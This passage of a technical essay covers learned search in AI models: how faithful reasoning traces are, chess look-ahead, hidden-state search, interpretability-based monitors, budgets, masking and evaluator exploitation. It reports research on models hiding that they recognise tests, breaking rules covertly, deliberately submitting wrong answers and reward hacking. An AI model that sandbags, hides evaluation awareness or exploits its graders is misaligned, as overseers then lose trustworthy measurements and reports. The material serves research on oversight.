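| Corridors, same method as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
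| Corridors, many short dead ends | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Corridors, long passages | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They present these results as support for their main finding, because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the untuned model, which solved 1.3% of the first kind. But training on paths alone did better than training on swapped traces on four of the five kinds, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing useful. Training on correct traces did better than training on swapped ones on all five. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path through a corridor maze, its trace was always valid too. The larger model's results give little support to the idea that trace content doesn't matter, and some evidence against it.

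Altering a trace is a more direct test. In the Countdown search for 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8, the model reaches 1, 2 and 4 and then writes 4 + 1 = 5, leaving 2 and 5. A tester can stop it there, change the line to 4 × 1 = 4, leaving 2 and 4, and let it continue. No operation on 2 and 4 gives 10, so a model that uses the trace should report a dead end. A model that had already computed its answer may write 2 × 5 = 10 anyway. Because sampling varies, the tester should compare many continuations of the original and altered traces. The comparison should cover the steps as well as the answers, since a model that reports the new dead end may then go back and find the original solution.

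Li and colleagues similarly corrected a single error in a trace and let the model continue. The success rate rose sharply, so the rest of the search depended on the corrected line.

Some evidence also comes from commercial models, though it concerns conduct, not search. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Covert rule-breaking became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. The text clearly influenced what the models did, but it did not always determine their answers. In the same study, one model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.

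In other experiments, however, replacing or removing parts of a trace didn't hurt the final answer (work cited in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang, 2026). The model may have ignored those parts, but the trace may also have repeated the information elsewhere, or the model may have worked it out again.

Kambhampati and colleagues, who also ran the maze experiments, argue that people should stop treating such text as a record of reasoning. They cite question-answering models that did better after fine-tuning on incorrect traces than on correct ones. They also cite a test in which readers rated DeepSeek-R1's traces the least interpretable, although those traces were the best for training other models. In another study, seeing a trace or its summary made people trust the answer more, whether or not the answer was right. The group accepts that some traces may be meaningful,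 and does not object to research into how the text helps the model itself, such as *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning steps matter.

Their evidence is strongest against treating a readable trace as proof that the answer is correct. It is weaker against the idea that the text helps the model. For example, wrong solutions that showed backtracking prepared Llama for reinforcement learning far better than placeholder text did.

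### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network can also plan without writing anything. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. They ran the network alone, with a single pass per position. It was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it learned which moves a search leads to without seeing the steps.

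The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move ends.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal activations for one square, at one layer, from the changed position into the original. When that square was the destination of the third move, copying at the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares averaged a reduction of 0.55.

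They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Each pass computes about 1.5 million attention values. Setting only the value that links those two squares to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's activations, to predict where the third move would end. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

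Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results show look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and uses information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

Correct look-ahead doesn't always lead to the correct move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would choose after each layer and collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones. The later layers, however, increasingly favoured safe play, which is usually sensible but goes wrong when the solution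 is a sacrifice, as it was in 87.3% of these puzzles. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of them. Finding a search inside a network therefore doesn't show that its result decides the output, which has to be checked separately.

### Search in hidden states

Language models can reason over several steps without writing them down. In hidden-state reasoning, the program takes the vector the network produces at the end of one pass and feeds it back in as the next input. It doesn't choose a token, so these steps leave no written trace to replay.

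Cheng and Zhang tested this in September 2026 on a graph problem. The prompt lists facts such as "A is B", each of which is a one-way link, and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems whose answers were three to six links away:

- One version answered immediately.
- One wrote out a proof before answering.
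- One processed six identical placeholder tokens before answering.
- One took six hidden-state steps and could still refer to the prompt when answering.
- One took six hidden-state steps and had to answer from those six vectors alone.

All the versions except the one that answered immediately did well on problems of familiar depth. On problems with answers 7 to 12 links away, the two hidden-state versions did best and the version that wrote proofs did worst.

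That last result is weaker evidence against written search than it seems, because the proof-writing version had trained only on shortest proofs, without dead ends, and so had to choose the right first link without exploring. It relied partly on how many links went into and out of each option, a pattern that happened to predict the answer in training. The experiment shows a risk of training on clean solutions, but it doesn't compare hidden search with written search that backtracks. The deeper problems all had 28 points and 38 links, so they tested longer routes but not increasingly large graphs.

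Cheng and Zhang used four kinds of evidence to identify what the second hidden-state version, which answered from its six vectors alone, had learned:

1. They compared its hidden states with forward search, which starts with one point and repeatedly moves to every point one link further on. Problems with similar sets of points at a given depth also had similar hidden states, and greater depths matched later steps.
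2. They swapped two links in a problem so that the other candidate became correct, then transplanted a hidden state from the altered problem into the original run. If the altered links were near the start, transplanting an early state could switch the answer. If they were further away, only later states could.
3. They replaced the network's 20 components one by one with their average output and kept only those it needed. Eight were enough to make the same choice as the full network in 90.9% of separate problems with 7 to 12 links. Eight components chosen at random managed 55.8%, close to chance.
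4. They altered individual parts of the remaining circuit. One attention head uses the left side of each fact to find it and the right side to retrieve the next point. The rest of the last layer adds this information to the state for the next step.

The transplants are the most convincing evidence because they show that changing the state changes the result in the order expected from forward search. A resemblance to forward search could otherwise be a by-product. Cheng and Zhang cite studies that found similar patterns in models with no hidden-state loop, where the patterns didn't always affect the answer. The match isn't exact, since six steps cover up to 12 links, so a single step must sometimes advance by more than one link. Accuracy barely changed with five or seven steps instead of six.

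### Inspection tools in late 2026

The chess and graph researchers both knew what to look for, because the chess puzzles came with solutions and forward search is a textbook algorithm. Researchers studying a large model's work on an open problem have neither kind of guide, and the model's network has far more than 20 components.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and now favours work that can help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning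 is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a search happens between the written steps, replaying the trace will check less of it.

Tools that turn internal activity into words have made more progress. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of these, the descriptions showed that the model recognised it was being tested more than 5% of the time. In most of those ten, its written reasoning almost never mentioned this. A description can help reconstruct an activation and still be partly wrong, so it needs testing in the same way as a trace.

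Another tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They present this work as preliminary. In a learned search, the lens might reveal a partial solution that the model never writes down. Lindsey writes that tools of this general kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

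Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the work in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. A list of what each neuron responds to would not by itself show which branches a search had considered or why it dropped them. Even with only 20 components to study, Cheng and Zhang had to intervene in the network to work out how its search ran.

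## Setting limits on a learned search

People can limit a search even when they can't read all of it. They can cap how much compute it uses, restrict what it outputs, require guarantees about its answers, and choose what it optimises. Some of these limits are rules in code that the model cannot break, while others are behaviours that training makes likely but that can weaken on problems unlike the training data.

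### Stopping a search in code

Before every model call, a program that runs an external search can check how many tokens it has used. *BOSS* (2026), a method for sampling and comparing answers under a fixed token budget, counts the prompt and output of every call toward that budget, including calls that compare candidate answers. If the budget is 10,000 tokens, the search has used 8,200, and the next prompt takes 600, the program caps the output at 1,200 tokens so that the total can't exceed the budget.

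A counter can also limit in-context search. Reasoning models produce an end marker when they finish reasoning and start their answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one version, in which a small program counts the reasoning tokens. At the limit, the program sets the score of every token except the end marker to minus infinity, so the model has to move on to its answer. The count must start at the first generated token, because the marker that opens the reasoning is already in the prompt template.

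This stop limits the reasoning but not the answer, which needs its own tokens. When both share one tight limit, long reasoning can leave no room for an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off under such limits and found that they did better with it off at every matched budget tested.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called this technique budget forcing and compared it with limits stated in the prompt. Their model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. Each row of the table covers five test runs with different limits.

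| Limit | Runs that kept to it | Best accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Number of tokens, stated in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| Number of steps, stated in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |

When the prompt allowed fewer steps, the model wrote longer ones, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. A search can therefore meet a limit as stated without saving any compute.

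Budget forcing can also prolong a search by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait". This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after six additions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested cutting answers short and adding "Wait" separately, and found that accuracy rose with length mainly because answers at the low end had been cut short. Adding "Wait" forces a model to write more but can't force it to try anything new. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 77.8% after one or two additions, with about 98% of its answers unchanged. The s1 model improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth because it alternated between answers.

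A forced stop also requires control over token generation. Wu accessed several models through an API, so had to rely on instructing them to stop. The distilled model kept reasoning despite these instructions.

Hard limits reduce accuracy most for models that normally write a lot. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models at limits from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. Without a tight limit, their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The models with shorter reasoning generally lost less accuracy as the limit fell. Long reasoning can be much longer than necessary, though. Wu found that s1 could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output.

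### Training a model to keep to a stated limit

Requesting a number of reasoning tokens in the prompt has little effect on a model without special training. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning depended more on the problem than on the request. On school word problems, the model used 433 tokens when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024.

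Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to follow such requests. They added "Think for n tokens" to each problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used GRPO with the reward

correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. A correct answer therefore scores higher than that wrong answer unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

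A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly the maximum length, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing. Because correct answers that run slightly over still earn some reward, even this version learns a preference for staying within the maximum rather than a strict limit.

On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but this understates the typical error because overruns and shortfalls cancel out. If the request is 1,000 tokens and two answers take 800 and 1,200, the average error is zero. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't cancel, was 18%. A further 500 training steps reduced it to 10%, with slightly lower accuracy at long lengths. Control was weaker outside mathematics, with an average error of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The extra training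 reduced these to 11% and 24%.

The exact-length version scored only about 1 point lower in accuracy than the same model trained with a similar context limit but no length requests, and L1-Max matched that model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both L1 models scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing, which often cut the reasoning off midway, whereas the L1 models had learned to write shorter solutions. They also searched differently at different lengths, using words for checking and self-correction about twice as often in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones.

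Later work has applied the method to larger budgets. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with L1's rewards on five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Requesting a length in the prompt and using a token counter to enforce a maximum work well together. If a model typically misses the requested length by 18%, asking for 1,000 tokens and stopping it at 1,400 would rarely cut it off and would still prevent very long answers.

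### Counting threads and document searches

Pan and colleagues trained their single-stream Countdown model on traces labelled by length, in steps of 512 tokens. The label chosen at test time sets the approximate length of the model's trace. With the 1,024-token label, the model occasionally wrote slightly more than 1,024 tokens.

Their parallel model had a label for the number of child threads instead, because thread length varies so much. The number of threads correlates strongly with total tokens but doesn't determine it, since three long threads can use more than ten short ones. The serving program starts every thread, so it could enforce an exact maximum number of threads by refusing to start another. Fewer threads meant lower accuracy. In a window of about 4,000 tokens, the parallel model led the single-stream model by about 20 points with ten threads and about 10 with six.

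In some searches, tool use costs more than tokens. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce AnySearch, which trains a model to answer questions with a limited number of document searches. They estimate that one commercial web search costs as much as 20,000 to 100,000 output tokens from the small models they used.

For the first 100 training steps, the limit falls from five searches to one, and before each decision the model receives the number remaining. For the other 400 steps, it receives only the total at the start. Correct answers earn a bonus for unused searches. The bonus shrinks on questions the model often gets wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to give up early on hard ones.

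The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions that require combining facts. The average number of searches is accuracy divided by the reported number of correct answers per search.

| Limit | HotpotQA accuracy | Average searches | 2Wiki accuracy | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 1.27 | 35.1% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 1.17 | 36.4% | 1.21 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 1.12 | 37.2% | 1.17 |

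In these figures, the model used slightly fewer searches as the limit rose, which doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it adjusts its searching in proportion to the limit. Its accuracy did hold up at a limit of six, which was not in training. The model searched sparingly and seldom came near its limit, so the experiment is a weak test of whether it stays within the limit when it would otherwise search more. The paper doesn't report how often the model tried to exceed the limit.

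Searching sparingly did not reduce accuracy overall. On about 12,000 2Wiki questions, a Qwen3-4B model trained with the bonus missed 77 that a model trained without it got right, but it correctly answered 417 that the other model missed.

### Masking forbidden tokens

A program can limit what a model outputs as exactly as it can limit the number of tokens, usually by masking. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and the program sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. In the number game Countdown, a mask could allow only operations on the remaining numbers. A hand-designed search gets the same result by generating only legal moves.

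Masking guarantees the form of any output that finishes before the token cap. It doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, and it can change which valid outputs the model produces. Suppose a model starts with token A or B:

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of then finishing validly | Share of the model's valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
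| B | 10% | 90% | 91% | 10% |

Without a mask, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of the model's outputs start with A and are valid, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% start with B and are valid, so ten in every eleven valid outputs start with B. The mask allows both tokens because each has at least one valid continuation, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then blocks nearly everything the model would have written after A, leaving only continuations to which the model assigned very low probability.

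Özgü, Wu and colleagues give a starker example in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). A model writes five binary digits at random, and the only valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each valid string should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

### Correcting the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to exclude invalid outputs without changing how likely the valid ones are relative to each other. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this formally as a requirement that the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs be the same with and without the constraint.

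The simplest way to do this is to sample without a mask and discard invalid outputs. In the example with A and B, 9.9% of outputs are valid, so each valid one takes about ten attempts on average. With a stricter grammar it could take millions.

A method called ASAp learns from invalid attempts. Each time it finds an invalid beginning, it subtracts that beginning's probability from the tokens that led there, so A's weight would gradually fall from 0.9 towards 0.009. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

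Özgü and colleagues estimate the correction in advance. Their method, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the estimated chance that the model would finish validly from there. With perfect estimates, A would get 0.9 × 0.01 and B would get 0.1 × 0.9, which are the right proportions. A small model learns to make these estimates from 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, using information that the parser already tracks. The mask stays on, so the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form.

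SHIM's full versions reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, averaged over several grammars. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM needs the unmasked model to produce some valid outputs, because otherwise every training example would have the same label.

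*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the language model instead. It samples outputs under the mask and rewards each complete output, so the model can learn to avoid tokens that are allowed but lead to poor results. This optimises for good outputs rather than those the original model considered most probable, which may be wrong.

How much a mask helps also depends on the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a mask matching the target programming language helped the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

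### Leaving room to reason

A mask that covers the whole output can prevent a learned search from taking place. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model must decide in a single pass through the network. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't always determine whether one point in a graph is reachable from another under this restriction, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. They also show that a suitable model can do so if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

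Their method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between two delimiters, such as double angle brackets around a formula. They tested it on word problems whose answers are symbolic formulas. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of formulas in valid form.

| Model | Mask on the whole output | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% (99%) | 29% (82%) | 38% (94%) |
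| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% (96%) | 21% (87%) | 31% (92%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38% (91%) | 43% (87%) | 46% (88%) |

CRANE was the most accurate method for all nine models in the test, but its formulas were in valid form 88% to 100% of the time. CRANE applies its mask only after the model writes the opening delimiter, and the test capped outputs at 600 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A program could address both limitations by combining CRANE with a forced stop. When the reasoning budget runs out, the program would insert the end marker and the opening delimiter itself, leaving enough tokens for the answer. The answer would then have the right form, and the search before it would remain unrestricted.

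### What exhaustive search and A\* guarantee

A search is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and optimal if the solution it returns is the best by some stated measure. Exhaustive search is complete when the tree is finite, the program generates every legal move, and the budget covers the whole tree. If a program tries 500 of the 1,152 Countdown paths and stops without finding a solution, there may still be one among the other 652.

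A\* needs further conditions to guarantee a shortest path. Each state must have a finite number of next states, every step must have at least some fixed positive length, and the estimate of the remaining distance must never exceed the true distance. The program must also reopen a state if it later finds a shorter way there. When A\* selects the goal, every other open route has an estimated total length at least as great as that of the route to the goal. Those estimates never exceed the true lengths, so no other route can be shorter.

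A single overestimate can break the guarantee. Suppose the route through P has length 1 + 3 = 4 and the route through Q has length 2 + 3 = 5. If the program estimates the remaining distance from P as 5 instead of 3, P gets a total of 6 and Q gets 5. A\* follows Q, reaches the goal at a total of 5, and returns the longer route without expanding P.

A trained evaluator may overestimate the remaining distance to the goal, but a search that uses one can still keep a guarantee. If the evaluator only sets the order in which an exhaustive search tries the branches, the search remains complete, and bad scores only slow it down. For A\*, the program can cap the learned estimate at, say, 1.5 times another estimate that is known never to exceed the true remaining distance. The path it returns is then at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

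### Why imitation loses the guarantee

A model trained on A\* traces has none of these guarantees. Training lowers the average error over the training tokens, but the model can still make a mistake at the one step where the best route branches off. Searchformer found a shortest plan for 93.7% of its Sokoban test puzzles, whereas A\* under the conditions above finds one for every solvable puzzle if it has enough time and memory. Reinforcement learning can raise such a percentage, but it gives no guarantee for problems outside training.

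A learned search is also unreliable when it reports that no solution exists. DeepSeek-R1 reached this conclusion on graphs where it had overlooked a connection. Repeated sampling gives only statistical evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, because at 1% a run of 300 failures would happen only 5% of the time. There could still be a solution that the model almost never finds. With nucleus sampling, some solutions may have a probability of exactly zero.

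An exact check on the final answer keeps out wrong answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find an answer when one exists. It also doesn't always show that the answer is the best one. It is easy to check that a path is valid, but showing that it is the shortest requires a lower bound on the length. If a safe estimate puts the goal at least 12 steps away, a valid 12-step path from the model must be a shortest one, and a valid 14-step path is at most two steps too long.

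Running an exhaustive search whenever the learned search fails also restores completeness, because the combination solves every problem that the exhaustive search would solve. Suppose a learned search takes 10 units of compute and succeeds 70% of the time, and an exhaustive search takes 100 units. Running the learned search first takes 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 units on average. This works only on problems small enough to search exhaustively.

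### How harder search exploits a flawed evaluator

An exact checker can still accept wrong answers if its rule is incomplete. For example, a Countdown checker might test whether a formula equals the target but not whether it uses every number. Given 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, it would accept the shortcut 4 + 6. Suppose the evaluator also ranks shorter formulas higher, so the shortcut outranks any real solution, and the model writes a real solution in 30% of samples and the shortcut in 1%. Best-of-n then returns a real solution only if the samples contain at least one and no shortcut, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

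| Samples | At least one real solution | Best-of-n returns a real solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Under 1% |

The evaluator's score for the chosen answer never stops improving, so the score alone can't be used to detect when answers are getting worse. Hariri and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when keeping the most likely of 80 responses reduced accuracy.

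Best-of-n has a built-in limit because it can return only an answer it has sampled. It can therefore make any given answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. When n is 100, a shortcut that appears once in a million samples will appear in at most one in 10,000 results.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes the shortcut more common in the next round of samples. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only weakly restrains this. In the standard analysis, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer over an unrewarded one by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Pan and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their parallel model, which in practice allows almost any change. This was safe because their Countdown reward depended on a correct solution, but DeepSeek-R1's developers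 found that training against a model that scores individual reasoning steps led to reward hacking.

The main defence against a search exploiting its evaluator is a second check that neither the search nor the training can use, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample of answers. If the evaluator's score rises while results on the second check fall, the search is exploiting the evaluator, and the developer should sample less, stop training or repair the evaluator. Repair is easier in a hand-designed search because a corrected evaluator takes effect on the next run, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut may keep using it until further training removes it.
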